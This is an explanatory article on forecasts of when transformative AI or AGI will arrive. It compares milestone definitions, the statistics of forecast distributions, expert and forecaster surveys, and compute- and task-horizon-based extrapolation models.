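# Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and their influence on policy

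## What does a date for transformative AI refer to?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all of a programmer's work or outperforming people at every mental task. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish such forecasts, and most of them have moved their dates earlier over the past five years. The dates still differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI research will stop needing human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work down. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers conducted in late 2023, gives machines an even chance of being able to do every human job by 2116.

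Some of that gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and some from the two groups forecasting different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the American research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions, so clearer definitions will not resolve all of the disagreement.

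### The milestones

Transformative AI is the broadest of the terms. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that was about to make risks from AI a priority. It means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, under which any one of these is enough:

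- AI can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- AI can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a change.

Karnofsky's definition depends on the AI's effect on the world, not on how closely it resembles a human mind. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped science up enough, even if it were useless at most other things. Other writers have already used "transformative" for much smaller changes, so *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) separates levels of societal transformation, with Karnofsky's threshold well above those changes.

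Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the term used in headlines, and its meaning is the least settled. It generally refers to AI that performs most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, but Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions from the forecasting literature and industry. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". One group of researchers compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, and on their scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Other definitions require that a system set and pursue its own goals, which an AI that does office work very well might never do.

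Surveys of experts mostly ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other surveys have used the term for less demanding tests. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required only that AI carry out most professions as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required AI to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI could easily meet these three definitions years apart.

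The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has mostly stopped using the term AGI and has set narrower milestones instead. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first, Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point and still keep all its engineers, because engineers and AI together may be more productive than either alone.

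The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which does for research what the Automated Coder does for code. After that, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, as AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of them at once, since there may not be enough chips. For superintelligence, the group requires a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

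From least to most demanding, the order is roughly this:

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company's coding, well enough that the company would give up its human engineers before its AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research, well enough that a company would prefer it to the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| AGI | Most or all cognitive work, at least as well as people |
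| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive work, at least as well as the top experts |
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive work, much better than the best humans |

The order is only rough. An AI could match ordinary staff at most desk jobs and still be a mediocre researcher, so a loose version of AGI could come before the Superhuman AI Researcher. HLMI is the hardest to place. Taken literally, "every task" includes wiring a house, so a superintelligence without good and cheap robots would not qualify as HLMI. Transformative AI has no row because people disagree about how capable an AI must be to transform society. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the usual definitions of AGI, HLMI or superintelligence would probably count, and that much narrower systems might too.

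### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, "AGI in 2030" can refer to any of three stages, which Sarma and colleagues call capability existence, operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation. In the first, the first such system exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, widely used products and workplaces depend on such systems. In the third, the effects are large enough to measure in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast economic effects, but both may call the result a date for AGI.

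Their example is a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both could be right in the following invented scenario. In 2030 a company builds a system that matches people at nearly all office work. It keeps it in-house for a year, partly to speed up its own research and partly because regulators want assurances. Customers get access in 2031, but hospitals, banks and ministries spend more than a decade settling who is liable for mistakes, rewriting procedures and waiting for old contracts to run out. Employment figures show nothing unusual until 2045.

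The researcher's and the economist's dates could both be right, but that isn't necessarily likely, because it requires a gap of fifteen years and the evidence on such gaps is mixed. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors, though, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own introduction, which electricity could not do. Someone who expects that kind of help will find it hard to accept both dates.

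Survey dates belong to the capability stage, or even a little before it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For a set of narrower tasks, they counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to, so a task could count before anyone had built such a system. The question behind the 2116 date for automating every occupation came with the same feasibility instruction, yet Sarma and colleagues describe the date as requiring economic deployment. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents read the question that way too.

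Some forecasters instead mean the moment after which the outcome is no longer in doubt. When Open Philanthropy wrote of transformative AI in the next few decades, it meant an impact that would be more or less "locked in" by then, though not necessarily felt yet, much as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been locked in by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a widely read commentary on AI, includes among the things a timeline can measure the time until human decisions can no longer change how events play out. Official statistics will not record either moment when it happens.

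### Mode, median and tail

Nobody who takes forecasting seriously believes in a single date. What a careful forecaster holds is a spread of probability over many years, and the published year is one number taken from it. Which number makes a large difference. Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2025, distributes 100 percentage points over the years in which AGI might arrive:

| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
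|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 13% | 23% |
| 2028 | 10% | 33% |
| 2029 | 7% | 40% |
| 2030 | 5% | 45% |
| 2031 | 4% | 49% |
| 2032 | 3% | 52% |
| 2033–2040 | 16% | 68% |
| 2041–2060 | 14% | 82% |
| 2061–2100 | 8% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

No single year has a better chance than 2027, so 2027 is the modal year. The running total passes 50% only in 2032, so the median date is five years later. Both numbers describe the same opinion. This forecaster can sincerely call 2027 the most likely year and should still refuse an even bet on AGI by the end of it, since 77 of the 100 points lie beyond. (An average date is no help here, because "never" has no date to average.)

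Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 23 points placed on 2025 to 2027 are gone, and the other 77 have to be scaled up to 100. The modal year becomes 2028 and the median becomes 2037. A median can therefore move five years later over three years without the forecaster changing their mind about how AI works. The same would happen to a forecaster with a poor grasp of the subject, so readers can't distinguish the two from the movement alone.

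The right tail of a forecast is the long stretch of small probabilities on late dates. Forecasts of arrival dates tend to have one because the arrival can't come before the present but could come at any time after it. Another reason, according to the AI Futures Project, is that computing power and the human workforce will probably grow more slowly in later years. If AI misses a milestone during the current burst of investment, each later year brings less progress than the ones before.

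Real tails can be enormous. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published these dates for Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

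These three work together and share a model. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are a little over two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart, so comparing only the medians would miss most of their disagreement. All three have since moved their forecasts earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, a much harder milestone, would arrive before 2028, with the same proviso about a deliberate slowdown.

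The best-known confusion of mode and median concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note to the foreword saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had already disclosed that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and changing it would have been annoying. The same announcement suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with events more likely to go slower. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland later put the claim about the mode a bit more loosely, saying that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years,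 or close to the modal one.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the April 2025 medians for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030, which was between two and three years later. Measuring from the year in the title *AI 2027* instead of from his earlier median would make the shift look like almost four years.

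### Dates that hold only on a condition

A forecaster can try to allow for everything that might happen before transformative AI arrives, including wars, recessions and new laws, or can give a conditional forecast, which is a date that assumes something specific. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has published conditional forecasts, and Lifland and colleagues assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the group's supporting notes implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but some members were assuming there would be none.

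The condition can shift a date by years. Say a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if nobody slows AI down and a 20% chance if governments do, and thinks there is a 30% chance that they will. The overall chance is then

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48.

The median falls before the end of 2030 with the condition and after the end of 2030 without it, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same in both cases. A reader who doesn't know which of the two dates is being given can't compare it with anyone else's.

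Survey questions can also be conditional. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when answering about HLMI, but gave no such instruction for their question about automating every occupation.

A law that slowed AI down would therefore leave the AI Futures Project's dates untested rather than refute them. For example, if a government capped the computing power that companies may use for training, the Superhuman AI Researcher might arrive in 2031 without showing that the forecast of 2027 was wrong. Lifland and colleagues would welcome such a delay, since they call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, in the same post in which they give the 2027 date.

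Such a conditional forecast is harder to prove wrong, though, and the exact wording of the condition matters. August's wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", makes it easier for the forecaster to argue that the condition failed. If investors lose their nerve, or a planning dispute delays a data centre, progress has arguably been slower than was feasible. Nervous investors would not obviously breach November's condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Anyone grading these dates in 2028 will first have to decide whether the condition held, and the answer could depend on which wording they use.

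## What do surveys, expert panels and prediction sites say?

Many of the dates people quote for human-level AI come from asking a large group and combining the answers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters every month. The website Metaculus lets anyone enter a forecast and revise it at any time. The years by which these groups see a 50% chance of something like human-level AI range from 2031 to 2116. Both the wording of the question and the choice of respondents can change the date by decades.

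### How AI Impacts arrives at a year

For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year and whose address they could find. They randomly gave each respondent one of two versions of the questions about dates. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents said how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years version, respondents gave the chance of reaching it within set periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI).

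Either way, a respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long right tail. They then averaged the curves. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the chance that respondent *i*'s curve gives for arrival by year *t*, the group's forecast is

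*F(t)* = (*F₁(t)* + *F₂(t)* + … + *Fₙ(t)*) / *n*,

and the published date is the year in which *F(t)* reaches 50%. For HLMI in 2023, *n* was 1,714 and the year was 2047. Nobody had to answer "2047" for that to happen.

The same method gives these dates for the first three surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance that all occupations can be automated by |
|---|---|---|---|
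| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved in six years, then came forward by thirteen years in little more than one year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that shorter period. A different mix of respondents doesn't explain the jump. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues included in 2023, but authors from those two venues made up 58% of the 2023 sample and gave much the same answers as everyone else.

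Expectations for narrower milestones changed much less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and the expected dates moved earlier by one year on average, though eleven moved later. Some of the contrast is unavoidable, because a milestone expected within ten years has less room to move than one expected in thirty-seven. Researchers may also have a fair idea of what folding laundry would take but little basis for estimating "every task", which would make the second date more sensitive to the general mood when the survey is taken.

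AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again. Even those answers are now about two years old.

The two versions of the question produced very different dates. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put an even chance at 2040, while those asked for its probability by a given year put an even chance at 2057. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found the same pattern in the raw answers. The median answer to "how long until an even chance?" was 20 years, but the median answer to "what is the chance within 20 years?" was 30%. Since AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the two groups presumably held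 much the same opinions. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so their 2047 forecast weights the two equally.

The forecast also depends on whether the curves are combined using the mean or the median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 31% and the median is 5%. With the mean, a confident minority pulls the forecast up in the early years and a doubtful minority holds it down in the later ones. For the automation of all occupations, Adamczewski calculates a 20% chance by 2051 using means, but an 80% chance only by 2843. Using medians, and combining the questions about tasks and occupations, Adamczewski gets 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice.

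The gamma curve matters less. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

None of these methods removes the disagreement among the researchers. Adamczewski calculates that a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. Few seem to realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot". Adamczewski recommends against quoting a single year from the survey and suggests giving the 20% and 80% dates instead.

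### Why do jobs come 69 years after tasks?

Grace and colleagues got the 2116 date by asking a separate random group of 774 respondents about every *occupation*, whereas the HLMI question covered every *task*. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so full automation of labour should come at most slightly later than HLMI. Respondents put it 69 years later, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

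One candidate is the assumption, attached only to the HLMI question, that science continues without major disruption. The raw answers give a rough way to check this. In the fixed-years version, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years. If disruption were the only difference between the two questions, then

chance of no major disruption × 0.5 ≤ 0.1,

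so respondents would have to think major disruption at least 80% likely. AI researchers can be gloomy, but probably not that gloomy.

Respondents may also have read the questions differently from how AI Impacts meant them. Besides the confusion between feasibility and adoption, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". Someone who imagines HLMI as a brilliant computer program, and full automation as including robots that do plumbing, could sensibly give dates decades apart for the two. It's also debatable whether an occupation is just a set of tasks.

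The earlier questions could also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents gave dates for four (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" jobs, ahead of science and healthcare, so some apparently expected jobs like their own to be among the last automated. Asking about full automation without these earlier questions would show how much they affect the answers.

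A third estimate from the same survey is much closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gives a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. But the slowest area would determine when machines can do everything, and the median doesn't show how long that area would take.

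Nobody knows which explanation is right, or how much each contributes. Adamczewski found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the date from the labour question. AI Impacts has contributed to this. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) led with 37 years to HLMI and said that it was "biasedly" leaving out the answers about labour. The statement that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 is accurate for one of two nearly equivalent questions, but the answers to the other support saying that they don't expect it this century.

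### Who answers, and who gets asked

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If the other 85% hold different views, the published dates don't represent the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

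AI Impacts also looked up details about the people who didn't respond. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they were only around a tenth of those invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and those who responded expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. Their group's missing answers would therefore make the forecast slightly earlier. Even if half of those invited had studied in Asia, restoring them to their full share would move an average date by less than a year (0.16 × 0.5 × 11 = 0.88).

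Differences in opinion are harder to check than differences in background. Most of the *FAQ*'s evidence is about whether people who fear AI are more likely to respond, with less about whether people who expect it soon are. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have produced the result. But this also means that more than nine in ten answered a very hard question about the future without having thought about it extensively, in a survey that takes about 15 minutes. AI Impacts treats the answers as rough estimates.

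Whom a survey invites probably matters more than who replies. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. Expectations differ much more between other groups. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at the AI company Anthropic and adults in the United States. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Part of this second gap could reflect real differences between jobs, because a programmer's job may well be easier to automate than a nurse's.

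### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Unlike a series of separate surveys, a standing panel questions the same people each time, so changes in the average can't come from changes in who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute started one in 2025. Its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of the general public and of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also puts the questions to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-term questions.

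The panel's date for AGI comes from a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
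- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote in the same post uses a different test, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

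The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median without the condition. But a 50% chance by 2050 if it happens this century, combined with an 80% chance that it does, gives only a 40% chance overall (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. Their unconditional median is therefore around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people.

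*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median date between 2040 and 2050 for AI that could do most professions as well as a typical human. The panel's date is almost the same, but the institute's test is much harder, so the experts of 2026 expect considerably more from AI by mid-century than the earlier group did.

The panel expects big advances well before AGI. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success on the benchmark run by METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Most of the panel apparently thinks AI will be able to do a day's programming long before it can do every office job.

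Yet the experts also think AI could transform society before they agree that AGI exists. The institute asked where AI will stand by 2040 on a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will rank with technologies such as agriculture and an 11% chance that it will rank higher, with the rise of humans, which makes a 35% chance of an impact on the scale of transformative AI. Their chance of an agreed AGI by 2039 is about 20% (0.8 × 0.25). The 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, which may explain some of the difference. The rest would make sense if panellists think AI can transform society without beating nearly every professional at nearly everything.

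It would also make sense if they expect the panel to be slow to agree. "A majority of panellists will agree that AGI exists" is a forecast about a vote. Suppose a panellist thinks that a system meeting the definition will go on sale in 2035, but expects some colleagues to point to an occupation in which it still falls short and others to dispute the cost comparison, delaying a majority until 2040. That panellist should answer 2040. The panel could also declare that AGI exists before it does. Using a vote lets the institute settle the question without judging every occupation itself, but it makes the date depend on what panellists believe about each other as well as about AI.

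A similar question led to a public dispute in 2025. In its first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would say each one best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of rapid progress, and a reader objected in the comments that this misreported the result.

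The reader was right, because a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow and one who thinks the rapid scenario quite likely could both expect 23% of the panel to vote for "rapid". The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI doesn't have this fault, since it asks for the probability that the vote passes one half, though that is still a probability about a vote.

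It's unclear whether the superforecasters' slightly earlier date deserves more trust than the experts'. Superforecasters have the better record on short-term geopolitical questions, but over the past 18 months they underestimated AI progress by more than the AI experts did, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

### Metaculus

In 2023, the median forecasts from three methods fell within eight years of each other. Grace and colleagues list a median date for AGI of 2039 from Metaculus and 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters. Their own survey gave 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). By 2025 the Metaculus median had dropped to 2031, but the superforecasters gave a date of 2047 the following spring.

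Part of that gap comes from how AGI is tested. Metaculus's best-known AGI question requires a single system that can, among other things, assemble a complicated model car from instructions and pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. A list like this can be checked without a panel's vote, but it can miss what people care about. An AI that could run a company might fail because it couldn't assemble the car. Another might pass every item and still be worse than a good accountant at accountancy, so it would meet Metaculus's criteria but not the institute's definition.

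Metaculus forecasters also choose themselves. AI Impacts can compare the people who answered its survey with those who didn't, but Metaculus has no list of people who could have made a forecast and didn't. People who forecast AGI in their spare time may well expect it sooner than most people do. However, they also follow the news and can update their forecasts the same day, which respondents to an annual survey can't do.

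Another problem with questions about distant dates is that nobody finds out for decades who was right. On short-term questions, good forecasters build up a record, and a site can give their views more weight. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive in 2060 gets no such reward before then, so they have little reason to spend time improving the forecast.

Betting with real money doesn't necessarily solve this. Metaculus users compete for points, but on some other sites people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract might pay $1 at the end of 2050 if AGI has not arrived. A trader who is certain of collecting, and who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, should pay no more than 1/1.04²⁴, or about 39 cents, unless the site pays interest on the stake. Anyone who reads that price as a probability would infer a 61% chance of AGI by 2050, even though the trader thinks there is no chance.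 Few people want to lock up money for that long, and when there are few traders, one person with a strong opinion and a modest sum can move the price a long way.

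## How do models turn computing power, task length and coding speed into a date?

Instead of asking people for a date, a forecaster can try to calculate one. Most of these calculations work the same way. The forecaster picks a quantity that grows as AI improves, estimates its present level and how fast it doubles, and decides what level would be enough for the milestone. If growth is steady, then

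time left = doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ present level).

A quantity that doubles every six months takes four doublings, or two years, to grow 16-fold. The hard part is knowing what numbers to put in. Forecasters have tried using computing power, the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. Each approach has at least one input that nobody can measure well.

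### Biological anchors

The landmark early attempt was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report of more than 200 pages that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. (TAI is transformative AI.) The growing quantity is effective compute, meaning the computation that goes into training an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The calculation had five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020.
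2. Project how much companies will spend on their largest training runs.
3. Project how quickly computation gets cheaper.
4. Project how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed.
5. For each year, work out the chance that the largest affordable training run is big enough.

Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so for the first step Cotra used several comparisons with nature. Some started from the human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI had to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation in every animal brain in evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra spread 90% of the probability across these comparisons and kept 10% for the possibility that all the resulting estimates were much too low. Cotra later summarised the result as a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and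 a median of about 2050.

Few forecasters would now defend that median. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks the inputs against later data from Epoch AI, using an analysis by John Crox that also covers a follow-up model by Tom Davidson:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson expected | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x |
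| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was much further off, and accounts for about three-quarters of the error in the bottom row.

A rough sum shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and Cotra's requirement was something like a trillion times that. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gets there in 22 years, around 2042. At 10.7-fold a year it takes less than 12, which means the early 2030s. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because the report limited how far algorithms could improve.)

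Cotra based the estimate for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition. In it, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for a transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the gains. Cotra acknowledged in the report having spent less time on this input than on any other major one. But even the unadjusted 1.7x would have brought the rough calculation's date forward only to about 2038.

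Nobody has trained a transformative AI, so it is still unknown whether the first step was right. According to Astral Codex Ten, the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, but this is an intuitive judgment. The blogger Nostalgebraist correctly warned early on that the elaborate model might depend on one or two weakly supported numbers.

### Davidson's feedback loop

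In Cotra's model, AI gets better every year but never helps with the research. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added that help by dividing hardware and software research into many tasks and assuming that AI could do more of them as effective compute grew. AI's work on these tasks improves algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more of the tasks. But ideas get harder to find as research goes on, and experiments need computing power as well as labour, so progress doesn't have to keep accelerating.

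The model's main new input is the gap between an AI that can do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and one that can do all of it. Davidson's best guess was that closing this gap takes 10,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grew 3.6x a year, that would take about seven years. Davidson estimated about three years, because AI would help with the work and investors would put in more money as it proved useful. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

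The feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Crox reran the model in 2025 and got 2030. Roughly half of that shift came from using measured growth rates, and the rest from Crox's estimate that AI could already do around 2.5% of AI research tasks. That estimate is little better than a guess, so Davidson's model, like Cotra's, depends on a very uncertain input, though a different one.

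### METR's time horizon

Forecasters have since moved away from comparisons with the brain, because they can now extrapolate from what AI systems do. Most of them use a measurement from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI systems the same tasks and asked how long a task could get, in human working time, before the AI failed half the time.

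The researchers used 170 tasks, nearly all about software. The shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One of the longer tasks is an eight-hour job to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals averaging about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

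Each AI then tried each task about eight times. For every AI, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizons turned out to be four to six times shorter. On a curve with a fivefold gap, an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

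Finally, they plotted horizons against release dates. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. When extended, the line reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Growth has since been much faster. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January 2026. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got a horizon of about 12 hours, though *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the best systems were solving nearly all the tasks, which makes it hard to tell how good they are. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish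 a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

These values are uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. It found that a plausible systematic error would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

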